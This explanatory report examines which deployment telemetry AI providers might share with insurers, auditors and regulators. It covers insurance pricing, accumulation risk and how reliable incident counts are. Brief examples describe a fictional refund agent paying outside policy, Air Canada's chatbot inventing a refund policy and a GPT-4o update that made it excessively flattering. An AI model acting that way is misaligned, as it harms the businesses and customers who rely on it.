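# What Deployment Data AI Providers Should Be Required to Share with Insurers, Auditors and Regulators

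## What deployment telemetry is and who holds it

Deployment telemetry is the data that computers record automatically while an AI system is in use. It can range from a count of requests to the full text of every exchange, together with each action the system took and each error it made. Providers, the companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that develop large general-purpose models and offer them to others, hold a great deal of this data, so they can see how people use their models and how the models fail. Insurers, auditors and regulators mostly cannot, although their work involves pricing or overseeing the risk. Insurers set the price of covering losses that AI systems cause, auditors check whether a company's claims about its system are true, and regulators enforce the law and warn others when a fault turns up. The policy question is which records the law should require providers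 to share with each group.

Insurers lack much of this data. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe the risk from AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight, as "largely unpriced and invisible". They estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to this risk (the amount of risky activity insurers cover) is in silent coverage, meaning existing policies whose wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses. That percentage can only be rough, since they also say that insurers lack the data. Many of the paper's authors work for insurers and brokers, who would gain from better data, but a few work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to supply it.

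*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that governments, too, have little idea how different sectors use AI. It argues that testing a model before release cannot make up for this lack of information, because the harm a model does depends on the tools people connect it to and the setting in which they use it.

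### One request through the supply chain

In a fictional example, a retailer puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent can look up orders, answer questions and issue refunds of up to $200 on its own. A member of staff has to approve larger refunds. A shopper writes that a $60 kettle has stopped working and asks for the money back. The retailer's policy allows refunds for two months and the kettle is four months old, but the agent pays anyway. Trout and colleagues cite a similar real case, in which Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy that the airline then had to honour. Unlike the retailer's agent, that chatbot could not issue refunds itself.

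The shopper, who is the user, can see the conversation and knows a few days later whether the refund arrived. The retailer is the deployer, the business that uses the AI system in its own work, and it often takes out the insurance. It has the order history, the payment ledger and the complaints, and it is best placed to say that it never owed the refund.

An application developer, which may be an outside software firm or the retailer's own staff, builds the agent. The developer's program combines the shopper's message with standing instructions (the system prompt), the order record and a list of tools the model may call, then sends it all to the model. The developer can log every part of this.

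The bundle goes to the model host, the company whose servers run the model. The host can record the time, the model version, the settings, the length of the text, whether a safety filter fired, and the text itself. It has no direct record of the payment, because the model only outputs the name of the refund tool and an amount. The developer's program then carries out the refund and reports the result in its next request. A refund on a four-month-old kettle therefore looks like any other in the host's log, unless somebody reads the text and compares the order date with the policy.

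The last holder is the provider, which trained the model. Provider and host are often one company. Stein and colleagues note that OpenAI is provider, host and application developer for ChatGPT, whereas Mistral developed its Large model and Microsoft hosted it. A provider that hosts its own model has everything a host has, for every customer. That breadth makes its records valuable. While the retailer knows about its own bad refunds, the provider could notice that refunds jumped at hundreds of retailers on the morning a new model version went live. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation risk.

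Even then the provider may not know whose refunds they are. Its customer is the software firm, and one firm may serve fifty retailers through a single account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes profiles that developers can file about their end customers. Without profiles like these, a provider with complete logs could still be unable to tell an insurer which ones belong to the insured shop.

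### Six levels of data, and incident records

Telemetry varies considerably in how much it reveals. The table sorts it into six levels, from least to most sensitive, with made-up entries for the refund agent.

| Level | What it holds | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Usage counts | Requests, volume of text, number of users | 40,000 conversations in March |
| 2. Settings and model version | Which model, which tools, which filters are on | New model version from 3 March; refund tool connected; content filter on |
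| 3. Safeguard events | Requests that a filter blocked or flagged | 120 messages blocked as attempts to manipulate the agent |
| 4. Aggregate categories of use | Shares of traffic by subject, with no individual text | 70% returns, 25% deliveries, 5% questions about store credit |
| 5. Agent traces | The ordered steps of one run, with tools called, approvals and results | Order looked up; refund tool called for $60; no approval needed; payment made |
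| 6. Full content | Every prompt, output and attached file | The shopper's name, address, messages and photograph of the kettle |

Trout and colleagues list what providers and cloud companies might supply to insurers, and their list includes some form of all these levels except the last. Counts are the easiest to obtain because providers bill by them. OpenAI classes usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content, so its promises about content don't cover them. Settings are mostly harmless to share too, but the list also includes how a customer structures its system prompts, and a retailer's system prompt may contain its refund rules word for word.

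Safeguard events are hard to interpret because a rise in blocked messages may mean that more people are attacking the agent or that somebody tightened the filter. Stein and colleagues add that requiring companies to report these events could give them a reason to detect less misuse, and that the details could help attackers.

Aggregate categories contain no one's words, but a program has to read the words to sort them, so the fourth level depends on at least brief access to the sixth. The categories help detect drift in what an agent is used for. If the retailer bought cover for an agent that handles returns, and a growing share of its answers are financial advice, the insurer is covering a use it never agreed to. Traces give more detail about individual events. They can show how often an agent takes high-impact actions, such as payments, and whether it ever reached the step where a person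 should approve them. A trace is as sensitive as full content unless the text is removed, which leaves a list of tool names, amounts and times.

The table is ordered by privacy risk to the people in the records, and a company may rank the data differently. For example, counts by sector or region identify no individual, but Stein and colleagues observe that they could reveal gaps in a market to competitors.

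Incident records are separate from telemetry. People create them after the fact, such as a finance clerk who questions a refund, a customer who complains, an engineer who writes up what went wrong, or a claims handler. They also include near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not, if someone records them. Telemetry doesn't identify which refunds were mistakes, so it can't be used alone to count failures. Incident records alone aren't enough to calculate an incident rate, which is incidents divided by exposure, and thirty bad refunds are a much more serious problem in a thousand conversations than in a million.

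Stein and colleagues instead divide the information by its place in the supply chain. Integration and usage information covers how models are built into applications and which industries adopt them, and model hosts usually have it. Application usage information covers what people do with an application in context, and usually comes from the application developer. Incident and impact information covers the effects on people and society. It comes more from observation than from logs, through incident reports, surveys of those affected, or employment figures. Stein and colleagues include declined requests and account closures in this last category, as measures of misuse. It seems better to treat a blocked request as telemetry, since a machine records it immediately and it has usually harmed nobody.

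More importantly, they argue that each part is more useful when combined with the others. For instance, usage data might reveal that many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, so a report of discrimination at one employer would be a warning about the rest. In the kettle example, the clerk's query becomes evidence about the model only once someone connects it to the trace of that run and the model version in use that day.

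### Where the provider sees little or nothing

Providers have promised many customers not to keep what passes through their servers. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, responses and the results of its classifiers (programs that screen text for misuse) for up to 30 days. For customers it has approved, it leaves the content out of these logs under a contract term called zero data retention. Anthropic says that under its similar arrangement it stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer, unless the law requires it or an automated system flags the exchange, in which case it may keep the text for up to two years. It also keeps the classifier results, so it can still hold the third level of data when it no longer has the sixth. Those results are of little use to the retailer's insurer, because safety classifiers look for things like cyberattacks and would be unlikely to flag a polite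 request for a refund on an old kettle.

What Anthropic retains depends as much on the product as on the contract. If the developer builds the agent on Claude Managed Agents and lets Anthropic host the sessions, Anthropic keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them, and zero data retention is not available. If the same agent instead uses the ordinary interface under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic may keep no transcripts.

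Data retention practices changed twice in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for its most capable models, the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 class, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers", according to its risk report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Many customers did find the rule hard to accept, especially in regulated industries.

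Both companies then took much the same approach, leaving the records with the customer and bringing the monitoring to the records. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a scheme in August in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text behind it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar scheme in September, in which activity data can go into the customer's own cloud account and flags go to the customer's own reviewers. Anthropic worked on the design with every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. So the firms whose agents an insurer or regulator would most want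 to monitor are among the most likely to have put their detailed records out of the provider's reach.

Those firms can share records directly. Anthropic has a trial feature that exports traces to a service the customer chooses, which could in principle belong to an insurer or auditor. A separate Anthropic interface already sends activity records to outside security platforms, but Anthropic notes that the records from its developer platform don't include prompts or responses.

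Providers can have even less access to deployment data when a cloud company hosts their models. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, rents out other firms' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, it copies each model into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider sees neither Bedrock's logs nor customers' prompts and outputs. But in June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers could use that model on Bedrock only if they accepted a setting that sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. By November, that setting no longer applied. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS itself keeps the material for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps all traffic for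 Claude Fable 5, but only traffic flagged by a classifier for most OpenAI models.

Who holds a retailer's data depends on which cloud product it uses, not just which cloud. AWS customers can use Claude through Bedrock, where AWS handles the data, or through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. Google Cloud also has one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. Different companies could therefore hold two retailers' records even if both retailers run the same agent on the same model in the same cloud, and a legal duty that named only the AI provider would cover only one retailer's records.

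The provider of an openly released model may have no record of how it is used. Once a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anybody can download and run a copy. Stein and colleagues point out that if the retailer runs its copy on rented cloud servers, a host still processes the traffic. If the retailer uses its own machines, it is one of many small hosts, and nobody could easily collect even usage counts from them at scale. The only logs of the kettle refund would then be in the systems of the retailer and its developer, if somebody had switched logging on.

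## How insurers would use telemetry to price AI risk

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by rewriting their policies, since few have the data to reprice them. US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover just because a plaintiff alleged that AI played a part.

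Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI will do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to exclude anything. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force, and that no insurer in the fully state-regulated ("admitted") market sold replacement coverage. Some British insurers are instead stating in their policies that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

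Most insurers' policies are silent on AI losses, neither excluding them nor explicitly covering them. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND read insurers' regulatory filings and found a large group of silent insurers, along with some that exclude AI losses and some that explicitly cover them. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) explains that they identified the silent insurers by elimination and had no data on how many insurers had adopted the industry's standard exclusions. If a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds has a silent policy, its insurer might pay for a loss the agent causes, but a dispute is more likely than under clear wording.

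The RAND researchers also looked at 249 lawsuits over generative AI and 713 public incidents. Of the lawsuits, 150 were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models, and 599 of the incidents involved misinformation and deepfakes. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that businesses that only deploy AI rarely appear in these figures. An underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, would find very little in the figures about refund agents.

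The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI in October 2025 against nine criteria insurers have long used to judge whether private insurance can cover a risk. CSIS reports that AI failed three of them, ran into serious difficulty on five and passed one. Two of the failures were maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, meaning the customer knows far more about its AI than the insurer does. (CSIS gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another.) Telemetry could reduce the asymmetry directly. Underwriters currently collect very little of it, and respondents to a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's of London market said insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI.

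### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues propose a schematic formula for turning data into a price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two shops with equal revenue run the same refund agent. One sells cheap clothes, and its agent handles 2 million conversations a year. The other sells furniture, and its agent handles 100,000. The insurance would cover failures such as the agent giving one shopper's address and order history to a stranger, which costs the shop $8,000 in legal fees and compensation. A wrong $60 refund would be too small to claim for.

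| Term | Clothes shop | Furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations a year) | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Probability of a costly failure | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Severity | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| *Expected loss* | *$80,000* | *$4,000* |
| System specification | × 0.9 | × 0.9 |
| Sector | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.25 | × 1.25 |
| *Expected loss after adjustments* | *$108,000* | *$5,400* |
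| Premium with a 20% profit margin | $135,000 | $6,750 |

**Severity** is the cost of one incident. Insurers would estimate it from past claims or, where there are none, from similar accidents without AI, since a leaked address does much the same damage whether a clerk or a chatbot leaks it. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely give dollar amounts, so most of these figures would have to come from insurers' own files. To estimate the largest losses, they suggest red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how much harm it can do. The range of losses should be much narrower for one type of agent doing one job than for AI as a whole. CSIS is pessimistic about estimating severity because AI losses have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada's chatbot to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement, but that settlement concerned pirated books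 used in training, and an agent that issues refunds can't cause that kind of loss.

**Probability**, the incident rate, is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues cite an index of AI incidents that roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of usage therefore fell by about 80% over those two years. An insurer that had only the incident count would have thought the risk had quadrupled. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and combine very different events, so the trend is weak evidence about any particular agent. Until insurers have enough claims data, they could use performance evaluations, which test a system on realistic tasks and count how often it fails.

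Telemetry helps most with measuring **exposure**. Insurers usually estimate it from revenue or headcount, which would make the two shops look identical. Trout and colleagues would prefer to measure usage directly, such as by the number of requests or the volume of text, much as some car insurers measure driving. They add, from anecdotal evidence, that usage tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production, which an annual questionnaire could easily miss. Text volume might double if the shops switched to a model that writes out longer reasoning, even with no more shoppers, so the number of conversations or refunds would be a better measure.

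**System specification** adjusts the price for features of the agent and its safeguards. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that autonomy should be one of the main rating factors because it affects both the frequency and size of claims. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve is a smaller risk than one that pays them without approval. Trout and colleagues want discounts to reflect how good a safeguard is. Some defences against malicious instructions hidden in text give firm guarantees by keeping instructions separate from data, whereas others rely on recognising attacks and can miss new ones. If the failure rate comes from tests of the agent being insured, it already reflects that agent's safeguards, so a further 10% discount would count them twice.

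**Sector** affects the risk because a mistake in financial services is more likely to bring in regulators than one in stock control. The customer can state its sector on a form, but the insurer would need data on categories of use to notice that the refund agent had started giving advice on store credit.

The **accumulation loading** covers losses that strike many policyholders at once, and it depends on data about the insurer's whole portfolio. The **profit margin** needs no telemetry. The formula divides by one minus the margin, which makes the margin a share of the premium, so $27,000 of the clothes shop's $135,000 is profit. The formula has no term for running costs. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates AI adoption, includes a separate charge for expenses in its premiums. If salaries and brokers' commissions made up another 30% of the premium, the clothes shop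 would pay $216,000.

### Why one price drives the light user away

If the insurer can't see usage and knows only that the shops have equal revenue, it might charge each the average of the two premiums, $70,875. That is more than ten times what the furniture shop's risk justifies, so the furniture shop would probably go without insurance. The insurer would be left with only the clothes shop, which pays $70,875 but has an expected cost of $108,000. It would have to raise the price to stop losing money, and that would give any other customer with a lightly used agent a reason to leave too.

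Economists call this adverse selection. The customers who stay are those who know they are getting a bargain. Hidden differences in safeguards can also cause it, because an insurer that can't distinguish careful customers from careless ones will overcharge the careful ones. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely although the models were similarly capable, apparently because their safeguards differed.

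Usage counts would solve the shops' problem, but the provider wouldn't necessarily have to send them to the insurer. The furniture shop has good reason to volunteer its own count, and its invoice from the provider would be decent proof. Once light users did this, an insurer could reasonably assume that a shop that refused was a heavy user. But a shop that shares a software firm's account doesn't get an invoice from the provider, so the firm or the provider would have to produce a separate count for it.

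### Which telemetry improves which term

Most items on Trout and colleagues' telemetry list fit naturally into the formula, and some could go in more than one place.

| Term | Telemetry on the list |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Patterns of API use (requests from the customer's software to the model); limits on the rate of requests and how often the customer hits them; number of tool calls |
| Probability | How often the provider's safeguards block requests; whether the agent reaches human approval steps as designed |
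| Severity | How often the agent takes high-impact actions, such as payments, running code or changing outside systems |
| System specification | Whether content filters are on; how the customer structures its system prompts; which tools the agent uses and in what order; the ratio of input to output text; how often the customer replaces its access keys |
| Sector | Anonymised categories of output, to detect a change of use |
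| Accumulation loading | Model versions in use |

The data on severity and probability are the weakest, even though they determine the cost of each conversation. A provider usually can't tell which payments, such as refunds, were mistakes, let alone how much those mistakes cost. Data on blocked requests are a poor substitute because the costly failures are the ones that no filter caught. Agent traces are more useful because they at least show missed approvals.

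Some of the least sensitive data is very useful to insurers. Request counts, model versions and filter settings improve estimates of the exposure, accumulation and system specification terms. Agent traces and system prompts are more sensitive, but they mostly refine estimates that an insurer could also get by testing the agent or asking the customer.

### Accumulation and the model version

Insurers need to know which model version each customer uses to estimate how much they could lose from a single defect. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI agents, and 600 of them use the same version of the same model. If a defect in that version costs each of them $50,000, the insurer loses $30 million. Without version data, the insurer can't tell whether such a defect would cost it $5 million, because its customers are spread evenly across ten models, or $50 million, because they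 all use the same one.

An insurer can't measure this danger by expected loss, which is the same whether the businesses fail independently or all at once. Suppose each of the 600 businesses has a 2% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 12 of them, costing $600,000, with a standard deviation of about $170,000 from year to year. If the 2% is instead the chance of a single defect that hits all 600 together, the average is still $600,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $30 million in the other. The standard deviation is then $4.2 million, about 25 times larger, and the accumulation loading pays for the capital the insurer needs to survive the bad year.

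Selling more policies doesn't remove the risk from a shared failure. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show that if such a failure has probability *q* and raises the average loss per policy by *D*, the variance of the average loss approaches *q*(1 − *q*)*D*² as the number of policies grows. If losses were independent, it would approach zero. In the example, that leaves a standard deviation of $7,000 per policy whether the insurer has 600 such customers or 60,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that even very accurate pricing must be combined with limits on cover, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), exclusions or a public backstop.

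An insurer would need to know which model versions each policyholder used and when. In 2025 OpenAI released a change to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, then withdrew it a week later. An insurer could not have used a January questionnaire to identify the policyholders who had used the altered model. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also track which cloud companies, tools and data sources their customers share, and note that nobody does this systematically yet.

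The risk is lower because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider. Backups work well against an outage but are less useful when a model keeps running and approves bad refunds, since nothing prompts the developer to switch.

Version data also can't capture every kind of accumulation. The RAND researchers identified legal shock, where a single ruling makes a common practice unlawful for many companies at once, whichever model they use.

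For now, insurers mostly avoid the problem. Trout and colleagues report that insurers' policies exclude failures of the underlying model and cap cover in the tens of millions of dollars. They recommend the exclusion as the most workable approach today. An insurer that excludes model failures needs version data much less, but its customers have no cover for a defect that affects them all at once.

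### What usage data leaves out

Usage was a very good guide to loss for the two shops because they had the same severity. Suppose instead that the furniture shop lets its agent cancel whole orders with suppliers, so that each failure costs $160,000. It would have a twentieth of the clothes shop's conversations but twenty times the cost per failure, so it should pay the same $135,000. An insurer that priced on volume alone would charge it $6,750.

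Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should price each run of an agent based on the customer, the task and what is at stake. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 runs, a flat price for the product was off by an average of $17,700 per run, while a price based on the agent's trace and the customer's circumstances was off by only $569. The comparison probably overstates their method's accuracy, because the simulated losses were calculated from the same inputs as the price, which was therefore bound to fit well. When they used their trace score to rank 5,000 real coding runs by danger, it scored 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the sequences of tool calls did only slightly better, at 0.676. No history of settled claims for AI agents exists yet, so nobody can check either method against real losses.

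Their approach also depends on facts that a provider doesn't have, such as the value of the customer's assets. They also warn that the same pattern can mean different things in different jobs. In coding, a large number of high-risk actions is often a sign of trouble, while a customer service agent may fail because it does too little. For example, a refund agent that refused every request would take few high-risk actions, but it would fail the customers who were owed refunds.

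Loss data go out of date. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task agents can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy. A failure rate from last year's claims may describe a model that the shop has already replaced. A single small customer's record also contains too little data to correct that rate. If the true rate is one failure per 200,000 conversations, the furniture shop has a 61% chance of a year without any, so its insurer would learn almost nothing from such a year. Even exact, up-to-date usage counts won't give the insurer a current price if it multiplies them by an outdated failure rate.

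For these reasons, Trout and colleagues would estimate probability largely from tests of the system as it is now. This weakens the case for making providers share data, since with the shop's permission an insurer can test the refund agent without seeing the provider's logs. But tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. To be 95% confident that costly failures happen less than once in 200,000 conversations, a tester would need about 600,000 simulated conversations without one. Software could run that many, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated shoppers behaved like real ones, and the tester would need data on real use to make them do so. Red teaming has a similar limitation, because a more inventive attacker may succeed where the testers failed.

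Underwriters also need some information that logs don't contain. Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information is about the people in charge of AI at the customer's company, including what authority they have and whether they can explain the agent's main safeguards. An underwriter would have to talk to them to learn this.

The paper's advice also suits its lead author's employer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Hinton lists among the sellers of standalone AI policies. The company also maintains a certification standard that requires quarterly performance tests, so it could gain from more testing as well as more telemetry. The paper discloses the link to the standard. It proposes starting with frequent audits and tests, then adding data from providers later to make cover cheap enough for smaller businesses. It recommends that governments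 require companies to disclose severe incidents, but for telemetry it recommends only that insurers form partnerships with providers.

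## What regulators and auditors need to measure

Insurers mainly need to know about failures that lead to claims, but many harmful failures never do. Suppose the refund agent wrongly denies shoppers refunds of about $60 each. Hardly anyone will sue over that amount, and the retailer's insurer may never pay anything. If the same model makes the same mistake with 200,000 shoppers at hundreds of retailers, they lose about $12 million in total. A consumer regulator would want to know about this but wouldn't find out from insurance claims. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that providers and deployers may be unable to detect such diffuse harms, which then come to light only if the people affected report them.

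Regulators also need to know how much whole sectors depend on one model. An insurer can protect itself by turning away some of the hospitals that use the same model, but those hospitals will still be using it when it fails. Misuse is also largely a matter for governments. No insurer has a policyholder who is a fraudster writing scam messages with a chatbot, and Trout and colleagues accept that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse.

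Auditors need to check whether a provider's safety claims hold in use. This is hardest for the systems that AI companies use internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that governments can't reliably tell which systems these are, or whether the companies follow their own stated safety protocols. Users, researchers and journalists notice some failures of public products, but they don't scrutinize internal systems, some of which are "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Data about customers' use wouldn't cover internal systems either.

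### The data regulators could request

Stein and colleagues propose a preliminary list of data that governments could request from AI companies. The table shows the items about usage and misuse, what a regulator could decide with each, and the drawback Stein and colleagues acknowledge.

| Data | Decision it would inform | Stated drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume | Which applications to study first, given how fast they are growing | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
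| Volume by sector | Whether a critical sector relies too heavily on AI or on too few suppliers | Could reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Volume by region | Whether regions that adopt AI do better economically, and which need help | Could reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Minutes of downtime a month | Whether outages do enough harm to require action | Competition already pushes hosts to avoid downtime |
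| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses to regulate first | Could reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Degree of tool use, such as web browsing | How closely to watch systems that could act on their own | The choice of tools may be proprietary |
| Anonymised chat logs from users who consent | Whether flattery, over-reliance or failed safeguards need a response | Privacy, and users who agree to share may not be typical |
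| Declined requests and closed accounts | Whether misuse is growing and safeguards are working | Companies may look for less misuse, and attackers may learn from the details |

Volume by sector is probably the most useful item for judging dependence, but providers would find it hard to supply. Stein and colleagues suggest using standard industry codes. A provider that sells to a software firm would then need a code for every business that firm serves. The US Census Bureau avoids this problem because it already surveys businesses about their use of AI. But a hospital may not know which model its software runs on, so a regulator would need the host's data to learn whether most hospitals in a region depend on the same model.

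Providers' commercial incentive to avoid outages seems a weak argument against collecting downtime data. A contract may compensate one hospital for an outage, but it doesn't reflect the extra harm when every hospital in a city loses the same service at once. Britain's financial regulator monitors the uptime of payment companies such as Visa, even though they also have strong commercial reasons to stay online. The objection to data on tool use is easier to avoid, because providers could report how many calls went to broad types of tool, such as payments or web browsing, without naming any product.

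### Why incident counts need exposure data

A count of incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails and how many of the failures anyone reports:

Reported incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

If the count doubles, a regulator who has only the count can't tell which of these changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) tested how misleading a count alone can be, using self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision and the miles driven. The paper compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news stories. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation.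 When the paper used each source to sort months into phases of risk, the two agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% by chance.

They also divided the database's incidents by miles driven. The raw count was flat while incidents per million miles fell, which they take as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. They had no equivalent of mileage for deepfakes, so they had to estimate exposure from how many people had starred eight popular software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

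US crash data for automated driving have the same gap. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires certain companies to report crashes, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report their monthly mileage by location in a standard format.

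The crash count also needed cleaning. In its own study, IIHS excluded 25% of the records because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest as milder than the crashes people usually report to police, which left about one record in six. Counting AI incidents is likely to be harder, because there is no agreement on whether near misses count. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether one fault that affects many deployments is one incident or many.

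NHTSA kept its reporting rules unchanged. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes them as a way to find defects early, and reports on driver-assistance systems have informed many investigations. Incident reports are therefore worth collecting even without exposure data, since one serious failure can justify an investigation. Regulators need exposure data to compare companies or find out whether a system is getting safer.

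### An incident rate from public data

Trout and colleagues tried to calculate something like road deaths per mile for AI, and estimated that incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They had no common unit for incidents or usage, so they built an index of each and compared how fast the two grew.

The incident index averages four series. One counts entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI, and another counts lawsuits. The other two combine disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which include content removed, accounts banned and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and businesses' spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

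Trout and colleagues set each series to 1 in 2023, where they had data for that year. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to 19.6% of its original level. When they removed one series at a time to test this result, the ratio fell to between 11.2% and 30.9%. When they removed two at a time, it still fell in 35 of 36 combinations.

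In the exception, Trout and colleagues removed both the news-based incidents and the lawsuits, leaving only what the companies disclosed, and the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible because Anthropic's series had almost nothing to start from. Still, the estimated improvement depends on including either news stories or lawsuits, and neither is a good measure of failure. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that public attention can increase the number of reported incidents, and that journalists may lose interest as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the second effect, growing under-reporting, is much larger. If so, the ratio could fall even if the technology didn't improve. The number of lawsuits depends partly on which legal theories lawyers think will work.

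The companies' figures have the opposite problem, because better detection increases them. They also mix harms that happened with harms the companies prevented. The usage index is also biased, because longer reasoning inflates the volume of text and Google's figures include the AI in its search engine. Trout and colleagues also note that they had only three years of data, that most of it concerns consumers rather than business agents, and that businesses have reasons to hide failures.

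Trout and colleagues' only comparison within one company is less encouraging. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Even this comparison required a judgement about what to count. The researchers sensibly excluded a large batch of shared links that OpenAI removed in 2024 after dropping a feature. Those removals made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year. We can fairly safely conclude that usage grew faster than publicly known incidents, but little else.

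### How much use it takes to rule out a rare failure

A provider could instead point to a large number of uses without a failure. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of no failures in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the highest failure rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a million, an auditor would therefore need about 3 million uses without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

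The clothes shop with 2 million conversations a year would take 18 months to reach 3 million, and it would probably have changed models by then. A provider could reach 3 million much faster by combining records from many customers, which is a strong reason for auditors to want provider data.

The calculation assumes that the uses are independent. An auditor would learn little about how the agent handles refunds from three million similar questions about late parcels. The calculation also assumes that every failure is detected. If the provider's monitors catch only 20% of failures, 3 million uses without a detected failure only rule out a true rate above five in a million. The auditor would need 15 million such uses to rule out a rate above one in a million.

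### Why better detection can look like worse safety

Suppose a model fails 100 times per million uses and the provider detects 20% of the failures, so it reports 20 per million. If the provider then improves its monitoring and detects 60%, it reports 60 per million. The reported rate triples even though the model is as safe as before. Exposure data don't correct for this, because both figures are already rates.

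NHTSA similarly warns that a car manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data to evaluate the system but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when federal investigators contacted the company.

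AI companies miss failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The monitors' true miss rate was probably higher, since the study couldn't include incidents that nobody noticed.

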